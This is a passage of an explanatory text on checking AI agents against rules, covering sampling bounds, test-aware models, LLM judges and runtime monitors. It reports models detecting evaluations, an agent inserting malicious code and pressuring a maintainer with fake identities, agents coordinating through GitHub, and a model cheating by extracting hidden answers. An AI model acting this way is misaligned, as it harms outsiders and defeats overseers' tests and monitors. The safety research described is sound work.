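Some researchers want to make proofs a condition for building powerful systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that a system is safe, as the makers of other safety-critical systems do. In the proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. None of these three components depends on how the system works inside. For the office, the specification could be the message rule, and the world model would describe files, the mail server and the people who write in.

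Much of the criticism concerns the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof holds only for a mathematical model, and that the physical world is too complicated to model well enough for the threats people worry about most. Bak and Tran's proof about ACAS Xu for fast aircraft gives his argument some support, because it assumes that the intruder flies straight and so does not cover one that turns.

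Supporters can reply that a world model only has to include everything that could happen, not predict what will. The most permissive environment, in which any email may contain any text, is a crude model that meets this requirement, and it is good enough for the message rule. The reply is much weaker for harms that occur through other people's actions, as with a rule that the assistant must never talk an employee into revealing a password. If the model allows the employee to react to a message in any way, every message could violate the rule, so the assistant must stay silent. A narrower model would permit some messages, but the proof would then depend on correct assumptions about how employees react.

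The specification raises a similar problem. Nobody has a formula for "harm", and constraints on trajectories can't express some of what people want, such as honesty. One could begin with narrow conditions whose violation would be serious, and the message rule is a candidate. But a proof would then show only that the system doesn't do these particular things, which is a weaker claim than that it is safe.

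Verifying a trillion-parameter model seems hopeless when the best tools struggle with a drone controller. The most promising answer is to verify what the large model produces instead of the model itself. The model could write a small program together with a certificate, and a simple checker would accept the program only if the certificate is correct. A faulty certificate fails the check, so the guarantee holds even if the model is careless or hostile. In the office, the language model might write the script that was previously written by hand, including its flag. But the script can't read an unusual request from a client and compose a sensible answer, which is why the office wanted a language model. If the model has to handle each request itself, the office can only enforce its rules from outside, through a monitor.

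*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that systems with such guarantees could plausibly remain competitive with those without. So far the evidence comes from aircraft advisers, drones and carts, where engineers can write down the laws of motion and a few numbers describe the whole situation. Existing verifiers would also have to change, because people mostly have to trust a tool when it reports a proof, whereas anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on that input. Kaulen and colleagues list requiring proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal for the competition.

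## What does a sample of runs show?

An office that can't prove anything about its language-model assistant can still run it many times and count how often it breaks the message rule. The same method works for the script, the planner and the hybrid. Testers need a record of each run and a way to label it as permitted or forbidden, but they don't need the code or the weights. A single forbidden run shows that the assistant's trajectory set isn't contained in the constraint. Clean runs are weaker evidence, whose strength depends mostly on their number.

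### The rule of three

Suppose the assistant breaks the message rule in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest violation rate that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time, we solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent runs have no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 violation-free runs, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million.

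The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of samples of this size would come out clean. It is not the probability that the rate is below 0.1%, which also depends on what one knew beforehand. Someone who has read the script's code, for example, has good reason to expect a much lower rate.

A few violations raise the bound considerably:

| Violations found | Upper bound after 3,000 runs | Runs needed for a bound of 0.1% |
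|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 7,800 |

The bound never reaches zero, and even 0.1% leaves room for ten leaks a year in an office that uses its assistant 10,000 times.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the corresponding test for injuries takes only 3.9 million miles, which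 the fleet could drive in two months.

Developers would also update the cars' software many times in 12.5 years, and strictly speaking each update creates a new agent. An office assistant is easier to test because a thousand copies can run at once in a simulated office, but those runs sample its behavior only in the simulation.

### Do the runs resemble ordinary use?

The bound applies to the conditions in which the sample was drawn. Suppose only one run in a hundred involves a private file. A sample of 3,000 runs then contains about 30 in which the assistant could have broken the message rule. If it broke the rule in none of them, the bound on violations per private read is about 10%. An office that starts using the assistant mainly for salary questions can rely only on this weaker bound.

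Testers can plant a private file and a hostile email in every run, which gives 3,000 useful runs instead of 30. The bound then covers only hostile emails like the ones the testers wrote, and real attackers may write better ones.

The derivation also multiplies n probabilities together, which is correct only if the runs are independent. Suppose the testers write 100 tasks and run each one 30 times. At temperature zero, a language model may do nearly the same thing whenever it gets the same task. In the worst case, the testers learn only as much from the 3,000 runs as they would from 100, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%.

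Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated a similar mistake. Eight equally good agents worked on ten tasks from each of 40 software projects. An analysis that treated the 400 tasks as independent found a difference between agents in 18.8% of the simulations, although none existed. Treating each project as a single unit reduced the rate of false findings to 3.5%.

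Repeating a test also makes a misleading pass more likely. An assistant that breaks the rule in 0.1% of runs has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without breaking it. If its developers repeat the test after each failure, making only cosmetic changes, the chance of at least one clean test passes 50% at the fourteenth attempt. Checking the results continually also makes errors more likely. Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs, and it contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of their simulations. A wider type of interval, designed for continual checking, did so in 99.5%.

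### Covering the cases

A few well-chosen runs can stand in for all the script's other runs. Whether the script sends depends on its flag. A tester needs to see it set the flag after a private read, send when the flag is 0, and refuse when the flag is 1. The wording of an email has no effect on these branches, so there is no need to try different wordings. Engineers call this branch coverage. (It isn't a proof in general, because a branch may work for some values and fail for others.)

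A neural network has no such list of cases. Even one of the small aircraft networks had about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of on and off units, and no combination corresponds to something a tester would recognise, such as "a stranger asks politely for a salary file". When a new email arrives, nobody can say that it belongs to a case the assistant has already passed. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a rare trigger that no practical amount of black-box testing would find.

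### Agents that recognise a test

Whatever its architecture, the assistant may also behave differently because someone is testing it. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full emissions controls only during those tests. Ordinary laboratory tests, however many were run, would not have shown what the cars emitted on the road.

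Language models seem to learn to detect tests during training, without anyone having to write a detector as Volkswagen's engineers did. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model developers scored higher than its predecessors. The models may be partly detecting writing style, since all of them judged transcripts written by one Claude model to be the most like real use.

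These scores measure what models can do when asked. They don't show whether a model's reasoning turns to whether it is being tested during its own work, or whether the answer affects what it does. The evidence on whether behaviour changes is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between conditions, and another in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as usual. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with recognising tests, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness they measure.

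Recognising a test can also make an agent behave worse. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), run by national AI institutes, testers asked an agent to invent an identity and use it to apply for a social security number. The agent complied, then added that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It might have refused if it had thought the task was real, so a test can overstate a violation rate as well as understate it.

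One partial check is to compare how often a model mentions that it is in a test during safety evaluations and in deployment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates, except in one evaluation of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). This suggests that the evaluations didn't look unusually artificial to the model, though the report notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. An office could avoid the problem by sampling its assistant's real work, but then every violation it counted would be a leak that had already happened.

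### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a hacking challenge in simulated networks. AISI reviewed the 122 runs and, according to its *Incident Report*, found ten in which an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

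Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. The 95% interval is 4.5% to 14.4%, using Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions in small samples. The models differed a great deal, however. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives these figures:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
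|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

So the overall rate of 8.2% applies only to AISI's mixture of models. The other five models had 44 clean runs, but their average rate could still be several per cent.

These intervals assume independent runs, but AISI's runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind. Most of the unsanctioned actions belonged to this one sustained line of activity, so nine runs of Mythos 5 provide less evidence than nine independent runs would, and the intervals in the table are too narrow. AISI also singled out this evaluation because something had gone wrong.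 The rate from the worst of many evaluations will tend to be higher than the rate across all of them.

The figures can't be applied to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without exceeding its remit. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The developers' customers don't get the models in this configuration, and most don't ask for help with hacking. AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

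The ten runs still show that two of the models could take such actions in that environment. If the constraint was "take no action against anyone outside the exercise", both models violated it, whatever the right interval is.

### Who labels the runs?

All these counts depend on labelling each run correctly. At 20 minutes a run, reading the records of 3,000 runs by hand takes 1,000 hours. Many evaluations therefore use a language-model judge, a model that reads the record of a run and gives a verdict.

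For violations with an exact definition, a short program can do better than a language-model judge. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on more than 2,000 runs by five models. Programs that matched tool calls against lists of forbidden actions found 27 safety violations. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, missed 12 of them, even though it had the full transcript and the programs' source code. Giving it the servers' logs as well didn't help, and it raised two false alarms. Ye and colleagues report that the judge sometimes rationalised the agent's actions. Human reviewers who didn't know which method had given which verdict supported the programs' results.

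Programs are worse at judging runs when the right answer can take many forms. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts reviewed the runs of web-browsing agents. The benchmarks' own rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful, because the rules often required one exact wording. Language-model judges passed too many runs, and at least 30% of the runs that each judge marked as successful had failed.

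A judge's accuracy also depends on the information it receives. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in 416 records of agents working with medical data. Judges that saw only the final answer could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. The benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. The judges and a rule-based checker with access to the full patient record together detected 97% of the errors. Showing the judges the agent's reasoning did not improve their performance overall.

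A program can check the message rule if the tools record every read and every send. A judge might also be able to check the reads. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), judges agreed well with people about whether a coding agent had read certain files, but did poorly when they had to follow all of the agent's actions through a long log. An office would need a judge or a person to decide whether a friendly email hints at a salary.

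### What labelling errors do to the count

Suppose a judge catches a share s of the violations and wrongly flags a share f of the clean runs. If the true violation rate is p, the judge reports

r = ps + (1 − p)f

If the true violation rate p is 0.1%, and the judge catches 80% of violations (s) and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs (f), the reported rate is 1.08%. That is more than ten times the true rate, and over 90% of the flags are false alarms. People can remove these by reading the flagged runs, which number about 32 in 3,000. Missed violations are harder to correct because nobody knows which runs contain them. If a sample of n runs contains no confirmed violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is 3/(sn) rather than 3/n. With a judge that catches 56%, as in Ye and colleagues' comparison, 3,000 apparently clean runs support a bound of 0.18%.

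If s and f are known, one can solve the equation for p:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges of commercial transaction agents, argues that published figures should include a correction of this kind. Such a correction can raise or lower a figure. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a judge assessed 855 responses by agents with memory. It wrongly flagged 112 safe responses and missed only two unsafe ones, so it measured a violation rate of 34%, compared with the human annotator's 21%.

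The correction is risky when an office compares agents that are built differently, because the judge's error rates depend on the runs it reads. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of *AgentRewardBench* in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Suppose a planner and a neural network both break the message rule in 2% of runs. The judge catches 80% of the violations in the planner's short runs but only 40% of those in the network's long runs. With no false alarms, it flags 1.6% of the planner's runs and 0.8% of the network's. If the office corrects both figures using the s it measured on the planner, it gets 2% and 1%, so the network looks twice as safe as the planner.

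Ameur and colleagues recommend having people check a random selection of runs from every agent. If each run has a 10% chance of being checked, each judging error found counts ten times in the correction, because it represents itself and about nine errors in unchecked runs. The result is right on average even if the judge is poor. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, correcting with a single pair of error rates left success rates off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random checks, the largest average error was below 0.3 percentage points.

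Random checks are less useful for rare violations. If a judge has missed three leaks in 3,000 runs, checking a random 10% of the runs has a 73% chance of finding none of them.

The human labels are uncertain as well. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators labelled 160 agent runs as safe or unsafe and agreed on 80% of them. The judge agreed with individual annotators 78.1% of the time, almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other. In the exercise by the national AI institutes, one judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of runs, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. Some of these disagreements were plain mistakes by the judges, such as classing a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In others, an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, which people counted as a failure but some judges did not. An office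 can settle cases of this second kind in advance by writing a more precise rule.

### Checking recorded runs with AgentRx

Language models can do some of the tedious work of writing precise rules for every tool. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that derives constraints and uses them to find where a failed run went wrong. AgentRx first converts the logs of different agents into a common format. It then derives global constraints, which apply throughout the run, from the tools' specifications and any written policy. At each step it adds dynamic constraints based on the task and what has happened so far.

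Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then be true. For the message rule, the guard would be "this step is a send" and the assertion "no earlier step read a private file". In one of the paper's examples, a shop's assistant looks up a product and tells the customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx writes a constraint that counts the options in the tool's response and compares the total with the assistant's claim. A program checks constraints like this one, and a language model checks any that need interpretation. Each violation goes into a log with its evidence, and a judge uses the log to pick the step from which the run could no longer recover.

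Barke and colleagues tested this on 170 failed runs that people had already analysed. The table compares a judge given only the run and a description of the failure types with a judge also given the violations and a checklist of questions about each type. The figures are the share of runs in which the judge picked exactly the right step.

| Type of run | Judge alone | With violations and checklist |
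|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 29.9% | 39.3% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Web and file tasks | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier collections | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The paper's main comparison shows larger gains because it uses the best setting for each type of run. Even so, the best result for retail was 42.7%. The constraints evidently help, but the judge still often picks the wrong step on most types of run.

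Some violations also misled the judge. In one cloud incident, a query failed because the database's address wasn't working, but the log was full of violations about how the agent had chosen its query, which pointed to the wrong kind of failure. AgentRx has an optional stage that removes constraints likely to raise false alarms. A cheaper version of AgentRx, which writes all the constraints at once, costs $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone. For 3,000 runs, the totals are $540 and $150.

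AgentRx needs only a log converter to work with a new type of agent, which makes it nearly architecture-neutral. But its dynamic constraints differ from run to run, so two agents with the same task may be checked against different ones. An office that wants to compare assistants should therefore use only the global constraints. It also shouldn't use AgentRx to estimate a violation rate yet. Every run in the test had failed, so the test doesn't show how many alarms the system would raise on runs where nothing went wrong.

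### Eleven hours or 270

The result of a run can depend on how it is classified, even when everyone agrees on what happened. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

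| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model and its runs are the same in every row, but the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

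The standard method in effect constrains trajectories by counting any run in which the model cheats as a failure. This can overestimate the model's ability, because cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success. It can also underestimate it, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Excluding the cheating runs altogether removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which provide most of the information about a long time horizon.

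An office faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose that in three of its 3,000 test runs the assistant read the salary file and then put a figure into a calendar invitation to an outsider, and that the rule doesn't specify whether an invitation is a message. If the office counts these runs as violations, the upper bound is 0.26%. If it counts them as compliant or leaves them out, the bound is 0.1%. The office should decide whether an invitation is a message before it looks at the results, because afterwards it will know which answer lets the assistant pass.

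## Can constraints be enforced without looking inside the agent?

To prevent violations rather than just count them in a sample of runs, an office can put a monitor between the assistant and its tools. The monitor receives each action just before it takes effect, compares the run so far with the rule, and stops the assistant if the action would break the rule. It doesn't use the assistant's code or weights, so the same monitor works whether the assistant is a script, a neural network, a planner or a hybrid. The rules it can enforce depend mostly on which events it can observe and which of those it can stop.

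### Watching and halting

Schneider called machines like his two-state one security automata. Such a machine has a set of states, at least one starting state, and arrows that each accept certain events. The monitor runs the machine alongside the agent. If an arrow out of the current state accepts the next event, the event goes ahead and the machine follows the arrow. If none does, the monitor halts the agent before the event happens. Here is the machine for the message rule on a run that ends badly:

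| Next event | State before it | Arrow that accepts it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check calendar | No file read yet | Stay, for anything but a read | Goes ahead |
| Send | No file read yet | Stay, for anything but a read | Goes ahead |
| Read | No file read yet | Move to "file read" | Goes ahead |
| Check calendar | File read | Stay, for anything but a send | Goes ahead |
| Send | File read | None | Agent halted, nothing sent |

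Until the first private read, only a read can change the machine's state, so the monitor can let everything else through unchecked. After the read, it needs to check only sends.

Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch an agent and halt it can enforce only safety constraints. A safety constraint is one whose violations always show up within a finite part of the run and can't be undone later.

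An external monitor observes one run at a time, so it can enforce only rules that each run satisfies or breaks on its own. It therefore can't enforce secrecy, which depends on how runs compare with one another.

A monitor must allow or block each action before it can observe what the agent does next. Suppose a rule requires a log entry after every email, so the run "send, log" obeys the rule but "send" alone breaks it. If the monitor allows the email, the agent may crash before logging it, which breaks the rule. If the monitor halts the agent before the email is sent, it also prevents the permitted run. So if an enforceable rule forbids a finite sequence of actions, it must also forbid every continuation of that sequence.

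Finally, the monitor has to halt a forbidden run after some finite number of steps. An assistant that never answers a request breaks the rule "eventually answer every request", but the monitor has no grounds to halt it at any step.

Schneider also gives an example from commerce, in which a seller whose customer has paid may do nothing except provide the service. A monitor can enforce this rule, but a seller that takes the money and then stops also obeys it. The customer would prefer a rule that payment guarantees service, but that isn't a safety constraint, so no monitor of this type can enforce it.

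An office can sometimes enforce a stricter rule in place of the one it wants. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent leaks all work this way, and the message rule is an example. If outsiders see only the assistant's messages, and it never sends one after a private read, its messages can't depend on what the private files contain. However, the stricter rule also blocks harmless messages.

### Events a monitor can't prevent

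Such a monitor also can't enforce some safety constraints. Schneider's example is a limit on how many seconds a user may wait for a resource. A violation happens at an identifiable moment, but halting the program can't prevent it because time keeps passing. If the limit counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, halting the program does prevent the violation.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this observation into a general test. They divide events into those that a monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe, and compare two rules:

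- After a failure, nobody logs in for at least three units of time.
- Every request leads to a delivery within three units of time.

The monitor can't prevent failures or stop time from passing. It can still enforce the login rule, because only a login can break that rule, and the monitor can refuse logins until enough time has passed. It can't enforce the delivery rule, because a tick of the clock breaks it. After a request and three ticks, no rule has been broken, so there is no reason to halt anything, and the monitor can't prevent the fourth tick, which breaks the rule.

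A halting monitor can therefore enforce a safety constraint only if every violation occurs through an event that the monitor can prevent. Basin and colleagues prove that, for any rule a finite automaton can recognise, such as the message rule, a computer can decide whether the rule meets this condition and, if it does, build the monitor.

By this test, an office that can control only file access or only email should control email to enforce the message rule, as long as the monitor is told promptly about private reads. If a user pastes private text into the conversation, the monitor can't prevent that read, but it can still enforce the rule by refusing every later send. If the monitor instead controls file access and sees emails only in the mail server's log, it can't prevent the send that completes each violation. It could refuse all private reads, but that would also forbid runs in which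 the assistant reads a private file and sends nothing.

### Holding actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can do more than halt the agent. These monitors, called edit automata, can suppress an action the agent attempts or insert one it didn't take. A good monitor must output only runs that obey the rule, and must leave a run unchanged if it already obeyed the rule. The second standard excludes monitors that meet the first by blocking everything.

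An edit automaton can enforce the rule about logging emails. When the assistant sends an email, the monitor holds it in an outbox and reports it as sent. When the assistant makes the log entry, the monitor releases both. If the assistant never makes the entry, the email stays in the outbox. A halting monitor couldn't do this, because "send" alone is forbidden while "send, log" is permitted.

The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings satisfy it. At each of these beginnings, the monitor can release what it has been holding. All safety constraints are renewal properties, and so are some constraints that require something to happen eventually.

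A monitor that holds back actions until no files are open can't correctly enforce the rule "close every file you open." An assistant might open files 1 and 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, open 4, and continue this way forever. The rule permits this run because the assistant eventually closes every file. But at least one file is open from the first step on, so the monitor would hold back the entire run.

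Holding actions back also works only if the agent can manage without their effects for a while. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't hold back an email until the agent has read the reply. So an outbox suits an assistant that sends reports, but not one that negotiates a meeting time with a client. The monitor also can't insert actions that need something it lacks, such as the user's secret key for signing a message.

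### Shields and fallback controllers

A monitor for a robot or other machine often has to intervene well before a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to calculate when to intervene. In one of its examples, a controller must keep a water tank from running dry or overflowing, and must hold each new valve setting for at least three seconds to reduce wear on the valve.

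Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and the open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second. If the controller opens the valve at 95 litres, the tank could reach 101 litres before the rules allow the valve to close. Opening the valve breaks no rule at the time, but a few seconds later the controller may have to either let the tank overflow or close the valve too soon. The monitor, which Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield, therefore stops the controller from opening the valve above 94 litres.

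A program finds such limits by working backwards from the states in which a rule is already broken. It marks those states, then marks every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state. It repeats this second step until no new marks appear. Each unmarked state then has at least one action that is certain to lead to an unmarked state, and the shield permits only such actions.

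A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe. Neither method requires knowing how the agent chooses, so the same shield can protect a half-trained network or a hand-written controller. But calculating which actions are safe requires a model of the environment, such as how fast the tank can fill, and errors in that model cause errors in the shield. Enforcing the message rule alone doesn't require this calculation, because an assistant can always do something other than send.

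The Simplex design, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), pairs a sophisticated controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have verified. The sophisticated controller normally runs the machine, and the simple one takes over if needed, while it can still bring the machine back to safety. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used the control laws of the older 747.

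Suppose a neural network steers an office robot towards a wall at 1 metre per second, and the simple controller can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 1²/(2 × 0.5) = 1 metre. The simple controller must take over at least a metre from the wall, plus a small margin for the time between checks. This distance depends on the robot's brakes and speed, so it stays the same if the office replaces the network.

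In the office, the hand-written script could be the fallback for the language model. After three refused tool calls in a row, for example, the script could take over, tell the user it can't finish the task, and pass the request to a colleague.

### One law for many agents

A single monitor is awkward when the agents run on different machines and belong to different companies. Naftaly Minsky and Victoria Ungureanu proposed an alternative in *Law-Governed Interaction* (2000). Each agent has its own controller, and messages between agents pass through the controllers at both ends. All the controllers carry out the same law, which specifies what to do when a message leaves or arrives. Each decision depends only on the event and a small record the controller keeps about its own agent, so no central monitor is necessary. The agents can be programs of any kind, or people.

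This design works for the two assistants that can leak a salary figure together even though each obeys the message rule individually. When the first assistant reads a private file, its controller sets a flag and attaches it to any hand-off. The second assistant's controller copies the flag into its own record and then blocks emails to outsiders. The assistants don't have to maintain the flag and can't remove it.

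Minsky and Ungureanu's controllers can also handle deadlines. The law can impose an obligation with a time limit, and when the limit expires, the controller takes whatever action the law prescribes. For Basin and colleagues' delivery rule, it could send a manager a notice that the delivery is late. This doesn't guarantee the delivery, but it does guarantee the notice, which a halting monitor couldn't do.

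### Monitors for language-model agents

Researchers have built several monitors for language-model agents since 2025. Only one of the systems below uses the model's internal token probabilities, and it has a version that works without them.

| System | Form of the rules | When it intervenes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | A trigger, a condition and a response | When an action sets off the trigger | Proposed actions and their context |
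| Agent-C, open-weight models | Predicates such as Before and After | While the model writes a tool call | Token probabilities, tool data |
| Agent-C, closed models | The same | Before a tool call runs | Tool calls, tool data, the ability to ask the model again |
| ContrAgent | Contracts in temporal logic | Before a tool call runs, or before its result reaches the model | Tool calls and results |
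| ProbGuard | Branching-time formulas about states | When the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold | Recorded runs and the current state |

Xiao and colleagues describe Agent-C as dependent on token-level control, but Kamath and colleagues tested it on closed models without that control. One of its rules lets an agent open a customer's order only if the agent has already successfully looked up the user and the order belongs to that user. The order's owner may not appear anywhere in the run, so Agent-C gets it from the shop's database. It then adds the proposed call to the run and passes the run and the rules to Z3, a program that solves logical formulas. Z3 checks whether the run still has at least one permitted continuation. If it doesn't, Agent-C discards the call. It can then regenerate from the start of the tool's name if the model is open-weight, but it has to send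 the whole prompt again if the model is closed.

Kamath and colleagues compared both methods on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. Both kept the agent within the rules in every retail task, so Agent-C's enforcement doesn't depend on access to token probabilities. With that access, the model completed 42% of the tasks and wrote an average of 359 tokens per call, compared with 37% and 600 tokens without it.

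They also compared Agent-C with other guards on a larger model, Qwen3-32B. These are their own figures for retail customer service, in per cent:

| Guard | Kept to the policy | Completed the task within the policy | Did what an attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 25.5 | 13.7 |
| DynaGuard, a language-model judge | 77.1 | 9.6 | 19.6 |
| AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 2.0 |
| Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 0 |

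The last column comes from a separate set of only 17 hostile tasks. If the formal rules match the written policy, the 100% follows from Agent-C's design, so the completion rates are more informative. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison, and AgentSpec's developers might have written better ones. With the same model, AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%).

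Attacks greatly reduce policy compliance even in stronger models. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 77.4% of all retail and airline tasks, ordinary and hostile combined. In retail alone, it followed the policy in 93% of ordinary tasks but only 24% of hostile ones, and it did what the attacker wanted in 29% of the hostile ones. With Agent-C, it never did what the attacker wanted in the hostile retail tasks, and its completion of ordinary retail tasks rose from 76.5% to 80.5%.

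Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun report that their system, AgentSpec, prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by code-writing agents and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots. Its responses include stopping the agent and asking the user. AgentSpec is the easiest of these systems to fit to a new agent, but its conditions apply to the current situation, so a rule about past events works only if the current situation includes a record of them.

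ContrAgent works only at the tool interface. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on SOPBench with a Gemini model, it held back on forbidden goals about as reliably as its competitors, and it interfered much less with permitted ones:

| Method | Completed permitted goals | Held back on forbidden goals | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedures | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
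| Second model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

ContrAgent's advantage over prompting grew with the length of the procedure. On permitted goals, the prompted model succeeded 87% of the time with one or two conditions but only 18% with ten or more, while ContrAgent never fell below 77%. In the healthcare tasks, ContrAgent succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 90% with no procedures, because the model sometimes didn't try again after receiving a refusal with an explanation.

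ContrAgent's results against attackers are less impressive. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded AgentDojo runs in which GPT-4o faced hostile instructions. ContrAgent reduced the attackers' success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 72.6% to 71.8%. A defence in which a language model removes unneeded tools reduced the attackers' success rate to 6.8% with the same task completion. Another version of ContrAgent's rules reduced it to 0.8%, but Xiao and colleagues had derived those rules from the same attacks. Replays also can't show what GPT-4o would have tried after a refusal.

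Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard, which predicts violations from a learned Markov chain, on simulated cars and household robots. For the cars, it predicted collisions or traffic violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead at a threshold that raised no false alarms. For the household robots, asking the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the robots still completed 80% as many tasks as they did without a monitor. Halting the robots under the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but they completed fewer tasks than when the agent was asked to reconsider. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how many completed tasks to give up for each violation avoided.

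When the model changes, Agent-C and ContrAgent can keep the same rules, but ProbGuard has to learn a new chain.

### Permitted steps that add up to a violation

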